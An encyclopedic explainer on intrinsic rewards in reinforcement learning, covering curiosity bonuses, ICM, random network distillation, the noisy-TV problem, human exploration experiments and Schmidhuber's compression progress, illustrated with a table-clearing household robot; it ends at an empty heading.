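# Curiosity, imitation, self-preservation and compression progress as intrinsic rewards for artificial agents

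## Reward and intrinsic reward

An intrinsic reward is one that a learning agent computes from its own state or learning, without reference to a task. An extrinsic reward is one for an outcome in the world that the designer wants, such as a finished job or a won game. The idea of intrinsic reward comes from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Computer scientists adopted it around 1990 to make machines explore and learn when no task reward is within reach. Candidate intrinsic rewards include curiosity, imitation of others, self-preservation and compression progress, which is roughly an agent's improvement at finding short descriptions of its experience.

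Intrinsic rewards are useful to engineers because many tasks yield an extrinsic reward only after a long run of correct actions, and an agent that acts at random may never get that far. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves between rooms picking up keys and torches, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit, so simple random exploration gets almost nowhere. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) gives a broader reason. An agent that builds up reusable skills before anyone sets it a task can combine them later, instead of working out every new problem from scratch.

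### A robot, a battery and a dining table

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The program might, for example, control a household robot with a camera, wheels, an arm and a battery. The robot's designer wants it to clear the dining table. The flat also has a spare room the robot has never entered and a person it can watch at work.

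At each time step the robot receives an observation (a camera image and a battery reading), takes an action (roll forward, close the gripper) and receives a reward, which is just a number. Say the designer sets it at 1 in the step when the table becomes clear and at 0 in every other step. The rule by which the robot chooses its next action from what it has observed is its policy. Learning changes the policy so that the robot collects more reward in the long run, and the usual measure of "the long run" is the discounted return:

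G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward in the current step, r₁ the reward in the next, and so on. The designer picks the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a clear table ten steps away adds 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, to the return. With γ = 0.9, it adds only about 0.35, so later rewards have less influence on what the robot does.

Many agents also have a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe given its actions. The robot's world model might predict that pushing the spare-room door will reveal a bed. This lets the robot plan, because it can predict the result of an action before taking it. Designers can also use the world model to compute a curiosity reward, which typically measures how wrong the model is or how fast it is improving.

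The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Textbook diagrams show it coming from the environment, which Barto thinks has misled people into supposing that all reward in reinforcement learning must be extrinsic. In a robot, the "agent" is only one component, and its "environment" includes the battery, the motors and the circuit that computes the reward. An animal's reward signals likewise all arise inside its body, even when food or a kind word triggers them. A designer who wants a curious robot can therefore keep the learning algorithm and change only the function that computes the reward.

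### Reward, learned want and instrumental motive

The reward signal is only the number that the designer's function returns, and training uses it to adjust the policy. What a trained robot pursues is a separate question, though people easily move from "the robot gets a reward for clearing the table" to "the robot wants a clear table".

A learned want is a product of that training. Many agents learn a value function, which predicts the return they will collect from each situation, and steer towards the situations it rates highly. Suppose the person switches on a lamp whenever she has finished eating. The lamp earns the robot nothing, but after enough evenings the value function rates it highly and the robot turns towards it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with secondary reward in animals, where a neutral stimulus becomes attractive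 because a primary reward, such as food, repeatedly follows it. A learned want can also be out of date. If the designer stops rewarding clear tables, the robot will keep turning towards the lamp until new experience corrects its predictions. If an agent has no explicit value function, an observer can only infer the want from the agent's behaviour.

An instrumental motive is something an agent pursues only because it serves another goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, describe a child who loves tennis, does not much like cycling, and cycles to the court. Maximizing expected return can give the robot the same kind of motive. If its battery is low and it starts on the table at once, it has an even chance of finishing in ten steps; otherwise its battery runs out. With γ = 0.99, its expected return is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45. If it charges first, it is sure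 to finish, but only after thirty steps, so its return is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Charging is therefore the better policy, even though the designer attached no reward to it. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 0.17 for starting at once and 0.04 for charging first, so starting at once is better.

Robots that look identical from outside may drive to the charging dock for different reasons. One has a homeostatic reward, which is a reward for moving an internal quantity such as energy towards a set point. A second has an instrumental motive. It plans ahead and charges because a flat battery would stop it from getting the reward at the table. A third has a learned want, because its value function has come to assign the dock a high value. If the table is permanently removed, the first robot keeps its battery full, the second stops charging, and the third keeps docking for a while before gradually stopping.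 The line between a learned want and an instrumental motive is not always sharp, since the dock acquired its value by being useful.

### Surprise in bits

Several intrinsic rewards borrow their units from information theory. The code length of some data is the number of bits needed to record it with a given model, and an event of probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Say the person goes to one of eight places in the flat at six each evening. A new world model treats all eight alike. After some weeks it gives the kitchen a probability of one half. When she does go to the kitchen, the record costs:

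- before learning: −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits
- after learning: −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit

Surprise is the number of bits needed to record a single new observation under the current world model. Learning can increase this number for some observations. If the other seven places share the remaining half of the probability equally, each has a probability of 1/14 and now takes about 3.8 bits instead of 3. The average per evening still falls from 3 bits to about 2.4, provided the new probabilities are right. That average is the entropy of her habits, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Compression progress starts from the 2 bits saved when an improved model records the kitchen evening again.

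### From Harlow's monkeys to curious machines

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily needs. In his theory, hunger creates a drive, eating reduces it, and the reduction reinforces whatever the animal did to get the food. He held that anything else attracts an animal only because it has become associated with drive reduction.

This theory had trouble explaining experiments that Harry Harlow published in 1950, in which rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles and learned to unlatch them without food, water or any other extrinsic reward. Other laboratories found that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. A follower of Hull could reply that the animals had learned to associate exploring with food. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists rejected this reply.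 Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Also, a secondary reward loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore continues to motivate animals. Both sides agreed that exploration helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether each animal has to learn this for itself.

Some theorists added a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense, because no bodily deficit causes them, no climax ends them, and an exploring animal often seeks more novelty instead of getting rid of it. He proposed a general motive to deal effectively with one's surroundings, which he called effectance.

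Daniel Berlyne instead explained exploration by properties of the stimulus. He argued that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity draw exploration, and that all of these depend on comparing pieces of information, such as what one expected with what one sees. He thought moderate amounts attract most. A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise fits this well. They put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had vertical stripes on its walls, which flicker past a running rat, and the other had horizontal stripes, which hardly seem to change. Rats that at first preferred the plainer, horizontally striped loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, while rats that began in the busier loop rarely switched. The experimenters interpreted this as the animals getting used to one level of complexity and moving up to the next. Barto calls Schmidhuber's later theory of compression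 a modern descendant of this line of thought.

Edward Deci studied intrinsic motivation in people and how payment affects it. *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), his report on three experiments, defines a person as intrinsically motivated when the activity brings no apparent reward except itself. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes his method, in which two groups worked on spatial puzzles in three sessions. One group earned a dollar for each puzzle solved in the second session, but neither group was paid in the first or third. During an eight-minute break in the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room and secretly timed how long people kept working on the puzzles when they could read a magazine instead. Puzzle time fell more in the group that had been paid than in the group that had not. When Deci gave praise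 instead of money, people stayed interested.

This evidence is weak on its own. The first experiment had 24 participants, and its effect was only marginally significant, as Ryan and colleagues acknowledge. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, Ryan and Deci (2000) rely instead on a later meta-analysis, which found that almost every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance undermines intrinsic motivation. However, they co-wrote that meta-analysis, and they describe the issue as hotly debated.

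The debate matters for machines because most curious machines add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, just as the psychologists Deci challenged had assumed people do. If Deci was right about people, these machines differ from them in this respect. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defines the reward at each step as the external reward, if there is any, plus the change in the estimated reliability of the world model's predictions. Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve such a model. An earlier design of his rewarded the agent for every mismatch between prediction and reality, while this one rewarded it for getting better at predicting.

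Barto, who was influenced by White, doubts that better prediction is the whole purpose of intrinsic motivation. He thinks control came first in the evolution of cognition and that prediction is useful only because it serves control. For example, people can't change the weather, but they can use a forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. He acknowledges that Schmidhuber would take the opposite view, and in 2012 he left the question open.

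In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that psychologists' theories, once put in terms of reinforcement learning, were not operational and were sometimes inconsistent, and they offered a formal typology instead. Their follow-up paper sorts rewards by what the agent compares. Knowledge-based rewards compare the world model's predictions with what happens, for example when a robot enters a spare room. Competence-based rewards compare a goal the agent has set itself, such as opening a drawer, with how well the agent achieves it. Morphological rewards depend only on relations among current sensor readings and need no stored knowledge or skill.

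The same paper distinguishes "intrinsic" from "internal". A child who does homework to get a good job one day has a reason that is internal but also extrinsic. Under the definition that Oudeyer and Kaplan take from Berlyne, an intrinsic motive cannot depend on what the sensor readings mean. Curiosity and compression progress meet this definition. A reward for keeping the battery charged does not, because it depends on one particular reading being the energy level, and a reward for copying a person seems to fail for a similar reason. In the wider usage, a reward is intrinsic if it comes from the agent's own state or learning rather than from a task, so a homeostatic reward counts. Singh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp computational line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, and see a continuum in how directly a rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success.

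### Three senses of "human-like"

A claim that a reward makes an agent human-like can mean that the agent is built from the same rewards as a person, behaves like a person, or values what people value. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

An agent's behaviour often doesn't reveal what reward, if any, drives it. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a child who does homework thoroughly out of fear of punishment, for the sake of a future career, or for fun. A teacher who sees only the finished pages could not tell which. This is why Deci needed a hidden observer to watch people left alone in a room. A robot can even load a dishwasher just as a person does without any reward, if its designer used behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to output the actions that a demonstrator took.

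Shared rewards do not guarantee shared values either. The rats in the striped runway presumably had much the same built-in motivations, yet they preferred different loops, and some changed their preferences with experience. Ryan and Deci observe that people find only some tasks interesting, and that no task interests everybody. A robot with a perfect copy of human curiosity would still have a battery instead of a stomach and a different history from a person's, and what it learned to want would depend on those as well.

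An agent can share people's values without sharing their rewards. A robot might rank outcomes as its owner does, and leave a plate on the table rather than risk breaking it, because its designer wrote that ranking in by hand. To find out whether an agent values what people value, one has to look at what it chooses when its rewards conflict with people's interests. Watching it explore a room, or comparing its reward function with a theory of human curiosity, does not settle the question.

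## Curiosity as a reward for novelty and surprise

Suppose the designer of the table-clearing robot wants it to look into the spare room without being told to. The simplest forms of curiosity reward an agent for going where it has rarely been (novelty) or for observing something it did not predict (surprise). Researchers often call this reward an exploration bonus, i, and usually add it to the extrinsic reward.

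### Counting visits and measuring surprise

A novelty bonus needs a record of how often the agent has been in each state, meaning each situation it can tell apart from others. If N is the number of visits to the current state, a common choice is

i = 1/√N

The robot gets a bonus of 1/√N on its Nth visit to the spare room, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some designers use 1/N instead, which falls to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Over a hundred visits to one room, the bonuses total about 18.6 with 1/√N and 5.2 with 1/N, while the reward for a clear table is 1. A designer who wants the robot to clear the table has to scale the bonus down.

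Counting how often an agent has seen each image fails with a camera, because almost no image recurs exactly and nearly every count stays at one. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable each image is, and used it to calculate a "pseudo-count" that is above zero for a new image if it resembles earlier ones. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent using pseudo-counts got through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with a best score of 6,600. Earlier neural-network agents could not reliably get out of the first room.

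A surprise bonus comes from the world model. The agent sees observation x, takes action a and then sees x′. Its reward is the code length of x′:

i = −log₂ p(x′ | x, a)

An outcome to which the model assigned probability 1 earns the agent no reward. With images, the model usually outputs a single prediction x̂, and the agent's reward is the squared error ‖x′ − x̂‖². If x̂ is the centre of a bell curve of fixed width σ, then −ln p(x′) equals ‖x′ − x̂‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The two rewards then differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so a larger error always means a longer code.

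An event can be novel without being surprising. If the robot is certain that pushing the door will reveal the spare room, its third visit there gives it a novelty bonus of 0.58 but no surprise reward. Conversely, if the person tosses a coin in the kitchen every evening, each toss gives the robot one bit of surprise, however often it has been there.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

An agent that tries to predict every pixel can get stuck watching things that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can say where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. They wanted a reward that depends only on things the agent can control or things that can affect it, such as another driver's car. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has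 four parts:

1. An encoder φ turns each camera image into a short list of numbers (288 in their experiments).
2. An inverse model takes the encoded images from before and after an action, φ(x) and φ(x′), and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder so that these guesses improve. The leaves give no clue to the action, so the encoder has no reason to keep them.
3. A forward model takes φ(x) and the action, and predicts the next encoding, φ̂(x′).
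4. The reward is the forward model's squared error times a constant: i = (η/2)‖φ̂(x′) − φ(x′)‖².

The inverse model only partly achieves the aim. Like the leaves, another driver's car doesn't help the model infer the agent's own action, so the encoder may drop it too. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness of the method.

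Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a maze built from the game Doom, with three runs per agent. The agent had to find a vest in one of nine rooms, and the environment's only reward was 1 for reaching it. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it never learned to reach it without curiosity, but learned to do so in every run with ICM. An agent with a bonus for information gain, which measures how far an observation shifts its beliefs about how the environment works, averaged 46%. From 350 steps away, an agent rewarded for pixel-based surprise also failed, while the ICM agent succeeded in two of its three runs.

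Pathak and colleagues also trained a curious agent on Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. It still got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new scenery. It stopped at a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Because it never saw the far side, it had no signal that there was anything there to explore. On the third level, a previously trained agent got worse with more training. Once it was stuck, it received almost no curiosity reward and its policy slowly decayed, which they compare to boredom.

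"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents driven only by curiosity in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no game reward and no signal when a life ended. Those with ICM-style features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. With more computing power, a curious agent discovered 11 levels of Mario. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

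These scores partly reflect how people design games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers keep players going by steadily showing them new things, so an agent that seeks novelty also earns points. When seeking novelty doesn't earn points, a curious agent can do worse than random play, and they give Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples. Nobody designs a flat so that an agent seeking novelty will also clean its dirty table.

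### Random network distillation

In the same study, an encoder with fixed random weights did almost as well as the trained one. Agents that used it beat random play in 70% of the Atari games. Random network distillation (RND), which several of the same researchers published later in 2018, builds the whole curiosity reward out of such a network:

1. A target network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers. It never changes.
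2. A predictor network trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce the target's output.
3. The reward for an observation x is the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where f is the target and f̂ the predictor.

The predictor's error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so it can be used like a visit count. RND therefore measures novelty, although it is calculated from a prediction error, and the predictor never has to predict what will happen next. To test the idea, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit increased.

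"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" (RND) distinguishes four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what is being predicted, a model that is too limited or lacks information, and training that fails to find the best available predictor. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND removes the randomness because its target, a fixed random network, always gives the same output for the same input. It also avoids the problem of a limited model because the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to match the target.

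The researchers tested RND on six Atari games with very rare rewards, adding the bonus to the game's score and keeping separate value estimates for the two. They compared it with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a bonus, and with a version that received a surprise bonus for failing to predict the next observation. The average final scores were:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Surprise bonus | Average human |
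|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But the bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! no agent found any reward. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of non-stop play at the Atari's 60 frames a second.

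Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. RND failed to produce long-range plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two of four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors that give points immediately. The bonus for saving keys was too small, and the agent saved them only by accident.

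Later methods have modified or replaced this design. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) describes a successor that trains the target network as well as the predictor. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies SGCRL, an agent that practises reaching a given goal and explores without any explicit reward for novelty. The paper uses RND as its comparison method. Researchers have also used curiosity bonuses to train language models.

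### A television in a maze

Surprise as a reward has a flaw that more training can't fix, known as the noisy-TV problem. When an outcome is random, even a perfect world model can't predict it with certainty, and its average surprise equals the entropy of the outcome. Suppose the robot can press a button that switches the television to one of 16 channels at random. Each press gives 4 bits of reward, however much the robot has learned. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever gives a discounted total of 4/(1 − 0.99), or 400 bits. If the spare room gives 100 bits of surprise in total before the world model has learned it, the robot gets more reward by staying with the television.

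A bonus based on visit counts only partly protects an agent from getting stuck watching a television. If the television has 16 channels, each picture soon becomes familiar and the bonus shrinks. But a screen of white noise never shows the same picture twice, so every frame counts as a first visit and gives the full bonus.

Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in their large-scale study. They used a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms, in which the agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward only for reaching it. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while a curious agent usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning, both with ICM's features and with random ones, though some agents eventually learned to reach the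 goal consistently with enough training.

The researchers had not noticed the problem in ordinary games, but it appeared in their RND experiments a few months later. The games in those experiments sometimes repeated the player's last action at random, a standard way to stop agents memorising a sequence of moves. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the surprise bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict whether one more step would take it across. This helps explain its score of 400.

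ICM is robust to noise that the agent can't influence. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the Doom agent's view with white noise, ICM still achieved a perfect score, while pixel-based surprise did much worse than it had without the noise. A television with a remote control is different, because a change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about the picture.

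RND should in principle be immune to the noisy television, since its target contains no randomness, but fresh noise keeps producing images that its predictor has not trained on. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested RND in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch it at any time. The noisy screen earned the highest RND bonuses of all the situations measured. The researchers then added a memory of past surprises, so that the agent was rewarded only for a new kind of surprise. This brought a moderate improvement, 0.9 against 0.85, and produced the only agent with a curiosity reward that beat one without, although the television still attracted it more than anything else.

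A noisy television can distract an agent considerably without lowering its success rate much. In the 2025 comparison with SGCRL, the television lowered RND's success rate by about 11% and SGCRL's by about 8%, although RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in the television room as SGCRL did. RND also visited 91% of the available states, against 36% for SGCRL, but many of those states differed only in what the screen showed. RND's high coverage therefore reflected wasted effort, so coverage can be a misleading measure of good exploration.

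Another remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error comes from randomness and reward the agent only for the rest. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in small grid worlds where a particular action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Agents rewarded for ordinary prediction error explored far less when this noise was available, while those given the corrected reward were almost unaffected. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) instead rewards changes in the world model's hidden state, its internal summary of the situation. In simulated T-shaped mazes with walls that changed colour at random, this reward held up better than one based on errors in predicting the observation.

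Both successes come from simple worlds, which is part of a wider pattern. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, finds that rewards for learning progress and for information gain about how the environment works both handle randomness well. Once the agent fully understands a television, it can learn nothing more from it, so these rewards fall to zero. But they are hard to implement, and researchers have mostly applied the information-gain versions in environments much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge. Pseudo-counts do well in that game but remain vulnerable to noise.

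### Comparing curious agents with human players

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) asked which rewards correlate with human-like play. They recorded seven agents for 100 million frames in each of three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge). Four were ICM and RND agents, each with and without the game's reward. Of the other three, one learned from the game's reward alone, one acted at random and one did nothing. Five of the seven also played a Minecraft task that rewards chopping wood, for a total of 26 agent-game pairs.

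The researchers shrank every frame to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They defined human similarity as the number of distinct frames that both the agent and human players reached, divided by the number that either reached. They then calculated how well each agent had done on three intrinsic objectives, whether or not it had trained on them. Input entropy is high when an agent's observations are many and evenly spread. The others were information gain and empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations. Across the 26 pairs, the correlations were:

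| Objective | With human similarity | With task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues conclude that designers who want human-like play should prefer intrinsic objectives to task rewards. The evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest. Even the most human-like agents shared only about 3.5% of frames with people in Breakout, 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge and far less in Minecraft. An agent that sees more of a game has more chances to match a human frame, so the measure itself produces some correlation with input entropy. The agent that did nothing scored lowest on every objective, which also raises the correlations. Input entropy and information gain correlated at 0.95 with each other, so the study can't separate them. The researchers also note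 that the set of human recordings was small and that they did not know what instructions the players had received.

The measure also records only which frames an agent reached, not why or in what order. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most human-like agent was RND combined with the game's reward, at 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for RND alone. People playing that game presumably cared about both scoring points and seeing new places.

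In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had adults and children play Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective or visible score. They compared these players with agents trained for a million steps on an entropy reward, a reward inspired by information gain or a reward tailored to the game. Adults explored better than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure. Human players who unlocked more of the game's achievements also had higher entropy and empowerment, but achievements were not linked to information gain.

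The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 0.79 that Matusch and colleagues found. Matusch and colleagues tested whether agents that gain information reach the same Atari frames as people. In Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues tested whether people who gain information get further than other people, and they estimated information from how often a player had tried each action in each state. They point out that a player can score highly on this estimate by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Their entropy result also needs caution because they counted a player's inventory as part of the state, so collecting wood and building a pickaxe raises both the achievement score and the entropy.

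### Novelty, surprise or information gain in people

To test what people seek when they explore, which a correlation with good play doesn't show, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a version of the noisy television for people in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants saw one picture at a time and chose one of three disks below it to move to the next. A path of six pictures led to a goal, and wrong choices led to two trap pictures. At the fourth picture, one disk led to a set of 50 other pictures, where two disks led to another of the 50 at random and the third led back to the path.

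Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path almost always led to the same one. The experimenters randomly chose that goal's value for each person. They recruited 63 people and analysed data from 57. The goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of them, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

During the first search, people spent more time among the random pictures in the second half than in the first. After that, those whose goal was worth 2 francs searched longest for a better one, and their searches got no shorter over the remaining four rounds. Some people in the 4-franc group kept returning to the random pictures although they had already found the best goal. Being lost does not fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants could later draw the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

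An agent that seeks information gain would lose interest once it had learned that the jumps were random. A novelty-seeker would keep going because its visits are spread over 50 pictures, so each picture stays fairly rare. A surprise-seeker would also persist, since every jump would still carry about 5.6 bits of surprise. To distinguish between these motives, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted reinforcement learning models to people's choices, combining monetary reward with an intrinsic reward. Novelty explained the choices better than information gain or surprise did. Simulated novelty-seekers also reproduced the main patterns in the data, though the researchers describe this as a check on a model they had already fitted rather than a prediction.

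*Novelty is not surprise* reports a similar result from another multistep task, in which novelty-seeking fitted people's behaviour better than random exploration or the pursuit of surprise or uncertainty. It also cautions that the result may not generalise to other tasks, because searching rarely visited places makes sense when people know that a reward exists somewhere. If the experimenters had asked for an accurate map instead, seeking uncertainty might have been the better strategy.

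Some evidence suggests that the brain treats novelty as a reward. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, a model that gave new pictures a higher starting value than familiar ones fitted people's choices best. Activity in the ventral striatum varied with the size of this bonus and overlapped with signals related to reward.

Other experiments suggest other motives. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues list studies in which surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment described people's behaviour. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that novelty and expected learning progress both influenced people's choices. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that the motive varies between experiments because the best strategy does. They simulated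 agents in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually the best reward for discovering every state and building an accurate world model, and novelty was usually best for visiting all states evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best result on all three measures. If human curiosity is a similar mixture, people may rely in each experiment on the part that suits the task.

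Novelty and surprise may also be less distinct than these model comparisons imply. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) derives both from one family of rewards, with a parameter that gives novelty at one setting and surprise at another. An experimenter could then estimate where each person falls on this scale instead of testing which motive explains curiosity better. The paper calls for experiments to test whether such a scale describes human curiosity better than existing theories do.

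## Compression progress defined

Novelty and surprise both put a value on an observation as it arrives. Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal is to wait until the agent has learned from the observation, and then to reward it for how much shorter it can make the record of everything it has experienced. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines the reward at step t + 1 as

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

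The agent's history, h(≤t+1), is all its observations, actions and rewards through step t + 1. A compressor is a program that records data in fewer bits without losing any of it. The agent has compressor p(t) before it learns from the newest step and p(t+1) afterwards. C(p, h) is the number of bits compressor p needs to record history h. A reward of 5 therefore means the new compressor records the same history in five fewer bits than the old one.

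Any world model that outputs probabilities can serve as a compressor, because the probability it gives an observation determines that observation's code length. Suppose that over 20 evenings the person in the flat goes to the kitchen ten times and to one of seven other places the other ten times. The robot's untrained world model needs 3 bits an evening to record this, or 60 bits in all. Its trained model averages about 2.4 bits, or about 48 in all. The robot's reward for the improvement is the difference, about 12 bits.

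This sum leaves out the bits needed to describe the model, so the robot could "compress" its history by using a model that stores all 20 evenings and therefore predicts each one perfectly. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) prevents this by counting the bits needed to specify the predictor as well as the bits needed to correct its errors, which is the principle of minimum description length. The model that stores everything now takes at least as many bits as the raw record. If the better model takes 5 more bits to describe than the old one, the robot's reward falls from 12 bits to 7.

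The old and new compressors must be compared on the same history. Suppose a designer instead compared yesterday's record under yesterday's compressor with today's record under today's. Today's record is one evening longer, so even a robot with a perfect world model would lose about 2.4 bits of reward every time it watched where the person went. In general, this mistaken comparison gives compression progress minus the surprise of the newest observation, so it penalises the agent for seeing anything unexpected.

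The size of the reward depends on the compressor and how it learns, as well as on the data. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. A learner that looks only for statistical patterns will do no better than guessing the next digit, and so will make no progress. But a short program can compute every digit, so an agent that can search for programs might find it and save a great many bits. He also suggests a version of C that includes running time, in which making a program twice as fast counts as much as making it one bit shorter.

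### Compressibility and its rate of change

Schmidhuber uses "subjective beauty" for how compressible something is to a particular observer at a particular time. An observer who has seen many faces can store one typical face and record each new face as a set of deviations from it. A face close to the typical one then takes few bits, and on this theory the observer finds it more beautiful. (His text makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, but his examples show that he means fewer bits are more beautiful.)

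He reserves "interestingness" for the first derivative of beauty, the rate at which the observer's code for the thing is getting shorter. Someone can find a face beautiful for years after it has stopped being interesting. Suppose the robot records a melody and spends each night trying to encode the same recording in fewer bits:

| Night | Code length | Compression progress | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
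| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 5 | −5 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | −5 |

The melody is most beautiful to the robot on nights 3 and 4, when its code is shortest, but most interesting on nights 1 and 2.

Schmidhuber's hypothesis is also called "maximising the derivative of compression", since the derivative of compression is compression progress. Some authors write "the derivative of compression progress", almost always by mistake. Taken literally, that phrase refers to the last column of the table, and a robot with that reward would get nothing for the second night, even though it learned as much then as on the first. Schmidhuber himself calls the reward the "first derivative of learning progress" in his 2010 paper, but then defines it as the first derivative of the model's quality.

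### The dark room

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) explains why rewarding an agent simply for having a compressible history fails. An agent with a camera could earn a high reward by staying in the dark, where every image is the same and the history compresses almost to nothing.

The table-clearing robot would minimize the bits it needs to encode what it sees by parking in the spare room with the light off. Each new black image would take close to 0 bits. Watching the person would take about 2.4 bits an evening even after the robot had learned everything about her habits, because her choices are partly random. More learning therefore wouldn't make the rest of the flat as easy to encode as the dark room.

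A reward for compression progress gives the robot a few bits while its model learns that the next image will also be black, and nothing after that. The robot also gets no reward for watching a screen of white noise, because no compressor can learn to shorten a record of the noise. In principle, this avoids the noisy-TV problem.

A reward of zero isn't enough to get the robot out of the dark room. The robot also has to predict where it could make progress, including in places it has never been. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper illustrates this with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent can learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. It has never seen what is in that box, but it has learned that red boxes lead to progress.

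### How the rewards add up

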